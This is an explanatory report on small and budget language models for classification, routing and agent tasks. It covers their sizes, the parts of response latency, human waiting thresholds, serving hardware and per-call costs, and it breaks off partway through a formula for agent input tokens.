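# Small, cheap, fast language models for real-time automation: what they can and cannot yet do

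## What is a small language model, and how fast is fast enough?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text should come next. It can repeat that step to write an essay, a one-word label for an email, the name of the tool that should handle a request, or the next click in a web form. Small language models are those that can run on a laptop or even a phone, or that a company sells for a fraction of the price of its best model. Developers build them into software for short jobs that recur thousands of times a day, usually with a person or another program waiting for the result.

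Companies use "small" for models that differ in size by a factor of about two hundred. Whether a model is fast enough depends on who is waiting and for what.

### What happens in a call

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Each maker splits text in its own way, so a token is not a fixed measure. Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, that the same text comes to about 30% more tokens than on the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

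A model handles a call in two stages. It reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding). The wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer is called time to first token. Many models also write thinking tokens, intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer and adds time and expense like any other output. An effort setting often controls how much a model reasons, but some models offer no way to skip this step. The model card for Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B*, a model for phones and laptops, describes "a pure reasoning model that always thinks before it answers", so it reasons before giving even a one-word label.

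A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. LFM2.5-2.6B has 2.69 billion of them, or 2.69B. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every parameter to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model instead contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. One example is Inkling, a large open model from Thinking Machines. According to Raschka's notes on its design, most of its layers have 256 experts to choose from. In each of these layers, a token passes through six of those experts plus two that are always on, so only about 4.2% of the model's 975B parameters, called its active parameters, are used for any one token.

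Developers can get more out of a small model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one task. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Thinking Machines trained an early version of Inkling-Small partly this way, with Inkling as the teacher. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026) describes a variant in which the teachers were no larger than the student. The company trained separate copies of one model to specialise in mathematics, code, tool use and other fields. A single student then generated its own answers, and the specialist in the relevant field corrected them token by token.

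Finally, quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and runs faster. For example, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4B parameters, which would take up about 53 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Storing most of them in a 4-bit format reduces the model to about 20 gigabytes.

### Three meanings of "small"

Most people call a language model small when it has few parameters in total. The total determines how much memory the model needs and, to a large extent, how many facts it can store. "Small" can also refer to the number of active parameters, which determines how much computation each token takes, or to price, which is often the only one of these measures a customer can see.

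A model can be small by one measure and large by another. The model in Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) has 276B parameters, of which 12B are active. It needs relatively little computation per token, but even at 4 bits per parameter it would take up about 138 gigabytes of memory, more than an ordinary laptop has. It is small only in comparison with Inkling, which has 975B parameters in total and 41B active. The successor in Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), released on November 5, 2026, is also called Small but has 594B parameters, more than twice as many, of which 17B are active.

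A model released two weeks later is small by the first two measures. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives a total of 26.4B parameters with 3.4B active, and reports running the model offline on a MacBook Pro during a flight. The active count is open to argument because half of the model's layers run three times for every token, which makes the computation equivalent to that of 5.4B parameters. *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, agrees on 5.4B but counts only 3.1B distinct parameters per text token. Anyone comparing "active parameters" across models has to check which of these counts is being used.

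Models meant for phones are smaller still. LFM2.5-2.6B needs under 2.5 gigabytes of memory, and Liquid AI measured it generating 30 tokens a second on a phone and 220 on a fast Apple laptop chip. The company compared it with models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families that have 4.7B to 9.7B parameters. Their names are a poor guide to size; gemma-4-E2B, for example, has 5.1B parameters.

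The table sets some current models side by side, using figures from Thinking Machines and Liquid AI.

| Model | Maker | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | Liquid AI | 2.7B | 2.7B |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 26.4B | 3.4B (5.4B counting repeats) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27B | 27B |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 30.7B | 30.7B |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 124.5B | 12B |
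| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | 276B | 12B |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 594B | 17B |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | undisclosed | undisclosed |

The last two rows fit the third meaning. Companies that sell access to their models by the token usually offer a cheap one at the bottom of the range and seldom disclose its size. Anthropic's specifications for Claude Haiku 5.5 list prices, input and output limits and a speed class, but no parameter count. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) calls Muse Ember the smallest in Meta's own range, which only ranks it against Meta's other models. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) calls GPT-6 Luna OpenAI's "lower tier" model, which describes its place on a price list. All three start at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per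 million written.

A model that fits on a laptop can cost more to use than a more capable one. Artificial Analysis ran one such model, Inkling 2 Mini, through its Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks. At the maker's own prices, it cost $0.59 per task and scored 20, while GPT-6 Luna, at its highest effort setting, cost $0.15 and scored 28. Inkling 2 Mini was also slow, averaging nine minutes per task, though the tasks are long and Qwen3.8-27B took 38 minutes.

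This report distinguishes two kinds of model. A small open model is one that anyone can download and run on a single graphics processor or device, which currently means up to about 30B parameters. A budget hosted model is the cheapest model a company sells by the token. Results for one kind do not carry over to the other, because outsiders know that GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are cheap but not whether they are small. Both kinds contrast with frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time.

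### How long people will wait

Research on waiting for computers is much older than language models. In *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968), Robert Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, sorted exchanges between a person and a terminal into seventeen kinds and proposed a time limit for each. A key press should register within 0.1 seconds, and the next page of a text should begin to appear within one second. Miller allowed two seconds for most back-and-forth exchanges and considered the conversation over after about 15 seconds. A system that slow should free its user to do something else.

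There can be a limit on acceptable delay because people in the middle of a task hold things in short-term memory, such as a name to look up or half of a telephone number, and these memories fade while they wait. Miller argued that delays cause "sudden drops in mental efficiency" once they pass certain points. If so, a system that takes ten seconds may be no better for some tasks than one that takes a minute. Delays also do less harm after a person has finished part of the work than in the middle of it.

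Jakob Nielsen, a software usability specialist, popularized a simpler version. As he restates it in *Time Scales of UX* (Nielsen, 2024), a response within 0.1 seconds feels like the user's own doing. Within one second, the user notices the delay but keeps their train of thought. Up to ten seconds, the user stays attentive but finds the wait unpleasant. After that, the user's attention drifts, and they have to find their way back into the task. Nielsen added in January 2024 that most AI systems missed the one-second mark.

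These limits began as estimates, though experiments give some support to the shorter two. Miller called his figures "the best calculated guesses by the author" and asked for studies in real workplaces to check them. A later literature review in the Web Performance Calendar, an online collection of essays on website speed, traced Nielsen's limits back to Miller's paper and questioned how much science lay behind either. The Web Performance Calendar also discusses a 2017 experiment by Forch and colleagues, in which people began to notice mouse lag at between 34 and 137 milliseconds, with an average of 65, so 0.1 seconds is about right. For the one-second limit, Shneiderman's 1984 review of experiments found that frequent users prefer responses in under a second for most tasks and get more done as responses speed up, although errors rise when the computer is too fast or too slow. The outer limit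 is the vaguest, with Miller putting it at 15 seconds and Nielsen at ten.

Speech has tighter timing. Stivers and colleagues' *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages, and found that speakers of all ten avoid talking over each other and leaving silences. Each language's average gap between turns was within about a quarter of a second of the overall mean. That mean was 208 milliseconds, according to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, with Japanese speakers averaging 7 and Danish speakers 469. The measurements covered answers to yes-or-no questions, so "200 milliseconds" is a typical value for one kind of exchange, not a rule for all conversation. *Human turn-taking development*, a review of how children learn to take turns, cites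 a newer comparison of 24 languages with an average of 59 milliseconds.

*Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* points out that people in laboratory tests need 600 milliseconds or more to begin naming a picture, though it cautions that naming pictures is rather unlike talking. People reply in conversation within about a fifth of a second, probably because they plan their reply while the other person is still speaking. A voice system that starts work only once it detects silence doesn't have that head start, so it must do all its work in a fifth of a second to sound natural.

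### Which limit applies where

A tool that makes suggestions while someone types, such as the rest of a word, faces the strictest time limit of any on-screen use. Miller wanted a typed letter to appear within 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and suspected that even this was too slow for skilled typists. A suggestion can probably take a little longer than a typed letter to appear, but it has to arrive before the writer has typed past it. LFM2.5-2.6B generates 30 tokens a second on a phone, which allows three tokens in 0.1 seconds, not counting the time for processing the prompt or any thinking.

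The target response time for speech is about 0.2 seconds, but a system can miss it and still be usable. Miller thought that people expect some response, even just a grunt, within two to four seconds of speaking to someone, and that longer silences become embarrassing. A voice assistant that takes a second to answer will therefore seem slow rather than broken.

A one-second response is fast enough when a person clicks through screens and a model does something after each click, such as filling in a field or sorting a list. When the model does the clicking, the delays add up. *Beyond Scaling* (Tian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical autonomous task at 50 to 100 consecutive actions, each with a network delay of 200 to 500 milliseconds if the data centre is distant. That is 10 to 50 seconds of network delay alone. The paper argues for running such systems on the user's own device and takes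 these figures from other work, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. Even at one second per action, though, a task of that length would take 50 to 100 seconds, which is too long to hold a user's attention.

Miller anticipated a similar case, in which a manager orders a change to a production schedule. The system should confirm within four seconds that it has understood the command, but it may then take minutes to carry it out, because the manager has finished a piece of work and can turn to another. This seems a better standard than one second per click for software that acts on somebody's behalf.

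Background work has no psychological limit. Its deadlines are what Miller called operating needs, which apply regardless of how anyone feels about them, just as an aircraft must stay above its stall speed. A company that receives 10,000 emails a day has to label one every 8.6 seconds on average, but each can take a minute if enough of them run side by side. Total output is therefore the relevant measure, and Liquid AI measured almost 15,000 tokens a second from LFM2.5-2.6B on a single data-centre graphics processor serving many requests at once.

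### One request, three jobs

Developers mostly use these models for classifying, routing and operating. Anthropic sells Claude Haiku 5.5 for "classification, routing, extraction, and subagent tasks". A subagent is a model that does part of a larger job for another model. Meta lists tool calls, routing and extraction among the uses of Muse Ember. In an invented case that shows how these jobs fit together, a customer writes in an online shop's chat window that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid, gives the order number, and asks for a new one.

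1. The shop's software stores the message and finds the customer's account. This is ordinary code, with no model involved.
2. A model reads the message together with a list of a dozen possible labels and answers "damaged item". This is classifying. In the same call the model can copy out the order number, which developers call extraction.
3. A router, the component that chooses which model handles a request, decides who gets the case. A plain replacement can go to a cheap model, while a letter that threatens legal action might go to a frontier model or a member of staff. The router may itself be a model, which makes a second call, or a fixed rule that looks at the label, which needs none.
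4. The chosen model receives a list of the tools it may use and writes a command to look up the order. The shop's software runs the command and sends back the result. The model then writes another command, to create a replacement shipment, and the software runs that too. This is operating, and it has taken two calls.
5. One more call turns the outcome into a sentence for the customer.

The last two steps follow a standard pattern. In the example on Liquid AI's model card, a user asks about a job candidate's status. The model writes a one-line command containing the candidate's number, the surrounding program returns a short record, and the model rephrases the record as an answer. The model only writes text, and other software executes the command and accesses the database.

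That makes five calls, or four with a fixed rule as the router. The count rises steeply if the warehouse runs on an old program that can only be operated through its screens. The model must then look at a screenshot, choose a click or some text to type, and repeat with a new screenshot until it has created the shipment. Two commands become perhaps thirty actions, each with its own call.

A call site is a fixed place in the software where such a call happens, and the developer can pick a different model for each one. The consequences of a mistake also differ between call sites. A wrong label puts the message in the wrong queue, where a later step may still catch it. A bad choice by the router either wastes money or leaves a hard case with a weak model. A mistake in step 4 makes the shop ship the wrong item, or ship it twice. The time allowed depends as much on whether the customer is waiting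 as on the job. In a chat window, the shop has a few seconds to show that it has understood, but a customer who sent the same complaint by email wouldn't expect an immediate reply.

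## What decides how long a model takes to answer?

The wait for an answer has four parts:

wait = network + queue + prefill + (output tokens × time per token)

Network time is the trip to the data centre and back, and queueing is the wait for a free machine. Prefill, when the model processes the prompt, takes longer for longer prompts. Generation takes longer the more the model writes, including thinking tokens. A smaller model shortens prefill and the time per token but not network time, so it helps less when the network accounts for more of the call's total time.

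In the shop example, the label "damaged item" is about three tokens long, and the closing sentence to the customer is perhaps forty. Hosted models commonly write about 100 tokens a second. At that speed, the label takes 30 milliseconds and the sentence 400 milliseconds, but a thousand thinking tokens would add ten seconds before either. A model that writes twice as fast would save 15 milliseconds on the label, too little for anyone to notice.

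### The wait before the first token

The research group Epoch AI measured time to first token for several hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, none of them the cheapest in its range. The researchers turned thinking off, asked for the single word "OK", and varied the prompt from about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. They fitted the times to a curve with a fixed part and a part that grows with prompt length.

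For Claude Sonnet 5, the fixed part of the wait was about 0.47 seconds, and each million tokens of prompt added about 13 seconds. A 100,000-token manual therefore adds about 1.3 seconds. A 2,000-token prompt, enough for a customer's message and a list of labels, adds less than 0.03 seconds, so nearly all of the wait is fixed.

That half-second is an extrapolation, since the shortest test prompt had 50,000 tokens. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a curved fit gives a fixed delay of 0.65 seconds, while a straight line fits the data badly and gives an impossible negative delay. Still, a few tenths of a second is consistent with the network delays of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds that Tian and colleagues cite. The fixed delay takes up about half of the one second in which people keep their train of thought, and a smaller model in the same data centre would not shorten it much.

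Long prompts delay the answer, and the delay per token can grow with the prompt's length. Adding 10,000 tokens delayed GPT-5.6 Terra by 0.07 seconds when the prompt was already 100,000 tokens long, and by 0.22 seconds at a million. In the standard design, a model compares each token with all earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the length. Claude Sonnet 5 slowed by a steady 0.13 seconds per 10,000 tokens, so Epoch AI infers that Anthropic's models make far fewer of these comparisons. Compared with GPT-6 Sol, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol starts answering an 850,000-token prompt about two seconds sooner, but a 50,000-token prompt one second later.

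### Why writing is slower than reading

Reading a token takes microseconds and writing one takes milliseconds, mostly because of memory. A model's parameters don't fit on the graphics processor itself, so the processor has to fetch them from memory chips beside it each time it uses them. During prefill, it can fetch a parameter once and apply it to thousands of prompt tokens. During decoding, each token depends on the one before, so the processor must fetch all the parameters again for every token of the answer.

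The model must also fetch its stored context, which engineers call the key-value cache. For each earlier token of the conversation, the cache holds two sets of numbers in every layer, a key and a value, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again.

The processor cannot finish a token before the data for it arrive, which gives a lower bound:

time per token ≥ (bytes of parameters + users × bytes of stored context per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

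The number of users matters because one fetch of the parameters can serve several users at once, but each user's context must be fetched separately. When a mixture-of-experts model serves a single user, only its active parameters need to be fetched.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, set this bound against measurements. They work for Exstill, a company that is designing a rival to the graphics processor. In October 2026 they ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on an Nvidia B300, a data-centre processor with a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. The bound for one user with a conversation of about 16,000 tokens works out as follows:

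- At 8 bits each, the parameters take up about 2 gigabytes, which need 0.25 milliseconds to arrive.
- The model has 28 layers, each storing a key and a value in 8 groups of 128 numbers. That makes 2 × 28 × 8 × 128 = 57,344 numbers per token of conversation, or about 115 kilobytes at 2 bytes per number.
- The whole conversation therefore takes up about 1.9 gigabytes, almost as much as the model, and needs another 0.23 milliseconds.

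The total is 0.48 milliseconds. The B300 took 2.15.

| Users at once | Lower bound per token | Measured time per token | Total tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 ms | 2.15 ms | 445 | 994 mJ |
| 2 | 0.72 ms | 2.41 ms | 790 | 630 mJ |
| 4 | 1.2 ms | 2.95 ms | 1,284 | 459 mJ |
| 8 | 2.1 ms | 4.09 ms | 1,830 | 382 mJ |
| 12 | 3.1 ms | 5.35 ms | 2,094 | 361 mJ |
| 16 | 4.0 ms | 6.35 ms | 2,346 | 347 mJ |

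The measured time is almost exactly 1.8 milliseconds plus 0.28 milliseconds for each user. Fetching a user's context accounts for 0.23 of the 0.28, so the bound explains most of the growth. Fetching the parameters accounts for only 0.25 of the 1.8 milliseconds. The bound does not explain the remaining 1.6 milliseconds or so, which stay the same however many users share the processor.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute most of this remainder to the layers of software and programmable hardware between the model and the arithmetic. For every token, a serving program schedules the work and launches a long chain of small programs on the processor, each of which waits for the one before. They infer this from the pattern of the delay and did not trace the software to confirm it. They also used vLLM, a popular serving program, without tuning it, and their company has a rival chip, so it benefits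 if the B300 looks slow. They concede that hand-tuned software would remove part of the overhead.

### Where shrinking a model stops helping

If the overhead is the same for every model, it limits how much speed a smaller model can gain. Manohararajah and Thangarasa timed seven open models of 0.5B to 8B parameters on the B300, with one user and short prompts. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has about a sixteenth as many parameters as the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, but wrote only about three times as fast. A straight line through these two models' times gives 1.1 milliseconds per token plus 0.17 milliseconds for each gigabyte of parameters.

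On that line, cutting a model from 8B to 4B parameters reduces the time per token by more than a third, but going from 1B to 0.5B reduces it by only an eighth, and the smaller model will usually be less accurate. Overhead makes up half the delay at about 6.5 gigabytes, or roughly 3B parameters at 16 bits each, and most of it below that size.

The threshold applies to one processor with one serving program. A phone's memory is far slower, so the part of the time per token that depends on model size is much larger there. Liquid AI's 30 tokens a second on a phone means 33 milliseconds per token, and a millisecond or two of overhead would be a small share of that. Shrinking a model probably continues to speed it up on a phone well below the size at which it stops helping in a data centre.

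### Batching and prompt caching

Batching means writing the next token for several users in one pass. Going from one user to sixteen multiplied the B300's total output by five and cut the energy per token by almost two thirds, but each user waited three times as long for each token. Someone reading a reply wouldn't mind, because 6.35 milliseconds per token is still about 157 tokens a second. But an agent that writes a thousand thinking tokens before it acts would take four seconds longer. Manohararajah and Thangarasa multiply energy by delay and find that the product varies by a factor of only 1.6 across the whole range of batch sizes, which shows that batching mainly saves the operator energy by making users wait longer.

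The trade is much better for short prompts. A 500-token classification request to Qwen3-1.7B has about 57 megabytes of stored context, which takes 0.007 milliseconds to fetch, compared with 0.23 milliseconds for the long conversations in the test. By the formula, an operator could label dozens of short messages at once with little delay to any of them. Long conversations would delay each other much more, because at 128,000 tokens the stored context is 15 gigabytes, more than seven times the size of the model.

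Prompt caching shortens prefill. The provider stores the keys and values for the opening of a prompt, and a later call that begins with exactly the same text can skip that part. The match ends at the first changed character, so developers put the fixed instructions first and the customer's message last. In its tests, Epoch AI inserted a new 16-digit number after a fixed opening so that nothing after the opening could come from the cache.

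At Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 13 microseconds per token, caching a 2,000-token list of labels would save less than 0.03 seconds, while caching a 100,000-token manual could save about 1.3 seconds. For short prompts, the main benefit is a lower price. Willison (2026), in a September blog post on falling model prices, lists cached input for GPT-6 Luna at a tenth of the normal rate, and Anthropic advertises savings of up to 90% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Storing the text may cost extra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a 25% surcharge for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model. The stored copy also expires (after five minutes in Epoch AI's tests on Claude), so caching suits steady traffic better than occasional calls.

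Caching may also make the wait more predictable. When Epoch AI's requests shared a cached opening of about 2,050 tokens, the typical variation in Claude Sonnet 5's time to first token on 100,000-token prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.14 seconds. Epoch AI suspects that these requests all go to the same data centre or machine, but did not test this. Caching does not speed up decoding, because the processor still has to fetch the stored context for each new token.

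### Quantization and speculative decoding

Quantization reduces the bytes in the formula and, like shrinking the model, helps large models most. At 0.17 milliseconds per gigabyte, going from 16 to 8 bits should save Llama 3.1 8B about 1.4 of its 3.85 milliseconds per token, but Qwen3-1.7B only about a quarter of a millisecond. In a long conversation, using fewer bits to store the context can matter as much as using fewer for the parameters. Quantization also lowers accuracy, since rounded numbers produce slightly different answers.

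Speculative decoding speeds up a large model with the help of a small one. The process repeats in short rounds:

1. The small model, called the draft model, writes the next few tokens, say six.
2. The large model checks all six in a single pass. For one user this takes barely longer than writing one token, because fetching the parameters takes most of the time either way.
3. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it disagrees with, and replaces that one with its own.
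4. The draft model continues from there.

If the large model accepts three drafted tokens and corrects the fourth, one pass produces four tokens. Drafting doesn't reduce quality, because the large model accepts or generates every token in the answer. If it always picks its most likely token, the text is identical to what it would have produced alone, and if it picks at random among likely tokens, each token has the same chance of being picked as it would without drafting.

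The gain depends on how long drafting takes:

speed-up = tokens per round ÷ (drafting time + checking time)

Drafting and checking times are both expressed as multiples of the time the large model needs to write one token. Fixed overhead does the most damage here. Manohararajah and Thangarasa found that Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 7.6 milliseconds on a B300 to draft six tokens. A single pass of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b takes about 1.9 milliseconds on comparable hardware, so drafting takes about four times as long as checking. With four tokens per round, the "speed-up" is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, a slowdown. In practice, a 1.7B draft model on the same B300 as gpt-oss-120b made decoding 4.7 to 8 times slower for one user.

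Providers therefore usually attach a tiny drafting component to the large model. It reuses the large model's internal calculations and takes a fraction of a millisecond per token. LightSeek says a component it made for the open model Kimi K3 makes decoding 2.15 times faster for one user but only 1.51 times faster for sixteen, because checking takes longer as more people share the hardware. The gain also varies with the text, because formulas and program code are easier to predict than conversation. Exstill trained separate draft models for five large models and got 4.3 to 5.2 tokens per round on school mathematics problems, but 2.9 to 3.9 on two tests of open-ended chat.

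Speculative decoding uses extra computation on rejected tokens and generally requires a new drafting component for every new large model. It also makes speed less dependent on model size, because it brings a large model's speed closer to a small one's.

### Chips that keep the model on board

Memory bandwidth limits a model's speed only if the processor has to fetch the parameters from memory. The Toronto start-up Taalas avoids this by etching a model's parameters into the chip as circuitry. Taalas says its first chip, HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B at close to 17,000 tokens a second for one user. A processor that fetched the same model from memory at that rate, even with only 3 bits per parameter, would need a bandwidth of about 51 terabytes a second, more than six times the B300's.

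The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas on August 6, 2026. Ordinary AI processors can run thousands of different models, but this flexibility takes more power and memory bandwidth (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon*). A Taalas chip runs only one model. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that switching to a new model means changing only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, and that Taalas says preparing a new design takes about two months. A second chip, HC2, is meant for models of about 20B parameters.

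HC1 also loses some quality because Taalas stores the model's parameters at 3 and 6 bits to fit them on the chip. Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested the company's public service by comparing its word choices with those of Llama 3.1 8B at full precision and of 35 quantized versions. They estimate that HC1 is 14.6% worse at predicting text than the full-precision model, or about as good as a 1.7B-parameter model. The estimate is indirect and comes from a competitor, though Taalas acknowledges some loss. The public service also accepts at most 6,144 tokens, which is plenty for labelling an email but too few for a long conversation.

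As a compromise, Exstill proposes a chip that would fix a model's architecture, meaning the layout of its layers and calculations, but let the owner load new parameters, so the same chip could take on a new task after a training run. Parameters and stored context would stay on the chip. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, a 1.7B model of Exstill's own design would serve twelve users at once and write a token for each every 0.05 milliseconds, or about 20,000 tokens a second per user. The B300 takes 5.35 milliseconds per token with twelve users, about 110 times as long. Exstill also expects its safety-filter model to return a verdict within a millisecond.

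Nobody has manufactured this chip, so its figures are estimates from detailed circuit simulations by the company that would sell it, while the B300 figures are measurements. Real silicon may behave differently. Exstill itself estimates that tuned software on the B300 would cut the advantage by about half. That would still leave a roughly 50-fold advantage, because the B300 has to fetch twelve people's conversations whatever software it runs.

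Exstill calculates that an agent's average reasoning turn would take 57 milliseconds to write, against 2.46 seconds on the B300, a 43-fold difference. Both figures leave out prefill and network time. Even if these estimates hold, adding a fixed delay of half a second to both would reduce the speedup users notice to about fivefold. The turn would still drop below one second, from 2.96 seconds to about 0.56.

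Nvidia sells a third type of system, the Groq 3 LPX, which spreads a model over the on-chip memory of up to 256 processors and can run any model that fits. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite a measurement by Artificial Analysis in which the LPX generated 3,400 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens. That is about thirteen times as fast as the B300, which generated about 260 tokens a second for one user with Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, a model about a quarter of the size. The LPX needs at least 64 of its processors to hold Gemma 4 31B.

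### Do cheap models answer sooner?

Budget hosted models do not consistently write faster than others. In Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Luna*, GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of GPT-6 Luna, writes 126 tokens a second, while xAI's Grok 4.6 writes 55. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Grok 4.3*, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3 are nearly level, at 118 and 119 tokens a second.

The number of active parameters seems to be a better guide to a model's speed than its price. Qwen3.5 35B A3B, an open model with about 3B active parameters, generates 170 tokens a second in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B vs Claude 4.5 Haiku*, compared with 92 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's older budget model.

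Specialized hardware makes a bigger difference than either. Cerebras, which builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026). That is about six times the speed of GPT-5.6 Luna, which was far cheaper per token. In February 2026 Willison quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that another model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, ran at over 1,200 tokens a second. Both speeds are company figures, and when the fast version of Sol launched in August, only selected customers could use it.

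Writing speed doesn't account for how much a model writes before it answers. Artificial Analysis also measures the time to the first token of the answer, after any thinking. The table combines its figures for GPT-6 Astra with those in Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, which covers the budget model Muse Ember and Meta's strongest model, Muse Wonder.

| Model and effort setting | First answer token | Time per task | Intelligence Index |
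|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 3.1 s | 3.1 min | 43 |
| Muse Ember, xhigh | 4.7 s | 3.5 min | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 5.9 s | 6.6 min | 52 |
| Muse Ember, max | 6.7 s | 4.2 min | 36 |
| Muse Wonder, high | 13.9 s | 12.9 min | 41 |
| Muse Wonder, max | 27.0 s | 18.0 min | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 200.4 s | 19.2 min | 57 |

Among Meta's models, the cheap one is clearly faster. But GPT-6 Astra at low effort starts its answer and finishes tasks sooner than Muse Ember at either setting. The comparison puts Muse Ember at a disadvantage, since it might well respond in under three seconds with less thinking. The index scores may also come from different versions of the test. Even so, the effort setting alone changes GPT-6 Astra's wait by a factor of 65, far more than the gap between the cheap and expensive models here.

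Response time also depends on the provider. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking on took 2.2 minutes per task on Amazon's service and 3.6 minutes on Google's and Microsoft's.

A small open model can run on the user's own device, avoiding the network and queueing delays of a hosted model. Suppose a phone generates 30 tokens a second, and a hosted model generates 100 a second after a fixed half-second delay. Ignoring prefill, the phone finishes first for answers of up to about 21 tokens. That is long enough for labels, routing decisions and short commands, provided that the model doesn't generate reasoning tokens first and the prompt is short enough for the phone to process quickly.

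For longer jobs, much of the wait may have nothing to do with the model. *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) contrasts Cerebras's claim of 4,400 tokens a second on gpt-oss-120b with a bug hunt by Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. With an AI system's help, Torvalds found a one-line fix after 24 test patches and 18 restarts of the operating system. Faster decoding would not have shortened any of the restarts. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the shop's old warehouse program would still have to load thirty screens even if a model could write all thirty clicks instantly.

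## What does a call cost, and when is the cheap model not the cheap choice?

Companies that sell hosted models charge by the token, at one rate for the prompt and a higher one for the answer. OpenAI gives its customers this formula for the token charge:

charge = fresh input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate

Output includes thinking tokens. For example, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, counts them as output for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

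The table shows standard prices in November 2026, in dollars per million tokens. The prices come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Pricing* and, for Muse Ember, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
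| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 0.20 | 40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 0.40 | 40 |

The two most expensive models cost a fifth less than the versions they replaced. GPT-6 Luna's price has not changed since its release in September, and OpenAI told Franzen that the price is permanent.

In the shop example, suppose the customer's message, the instructions and the list of labels total 2,000 tokens, and the answer, a label and an order number, is 20 tokens. On GPT-6 Luna, the input costs $0.00020 and the output $0.00001, for a total of $0.00021. The same call costs $0.0084 on Claude Opus 5.5, forty times as much. A company with 10,000 emails a day would pay $2.10 a day for Luna and $84 for Opus.

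A thousand thinking tokens would add $0.0005 to the cheap call, more than tripling its price to $0.00071. Haiku's customers can't rule out this extra charge because they can lower the model's effort but not turn off its reasoning (Willison, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026).

Caching lowers the cost of a call. If 1,800 of the 2,000 tokens are fixed instructions that GPT-6 Luna reads from its cache, the call costs $0.000048, less than a quarter of the full price. Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that need no immediate answer, and OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6 Luna for background requests with a two-hour window and 40% off for those with an eight-hour window.

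### Same token price, different bill

Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember have the same input and output prices, and both score 36 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort. But Artificial Analysis found that Haiku cost $0.41 per task and Muse Ember $0.14. Muse Ember cost less mostly because it produced roughly a third as many output tokens and its cached input is 60% cheaper. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 33 and cost even more than Haiku, $0.60 per task, although its off-peak token prices are only 20% to 50% above Haiku's.

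The index consists largely of long tasks, so the threefold gap doesn't apply to a single label. It matters for agents, which usually send their whole history with every call. If the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds k more, then n steps send

total input = n × P + k × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

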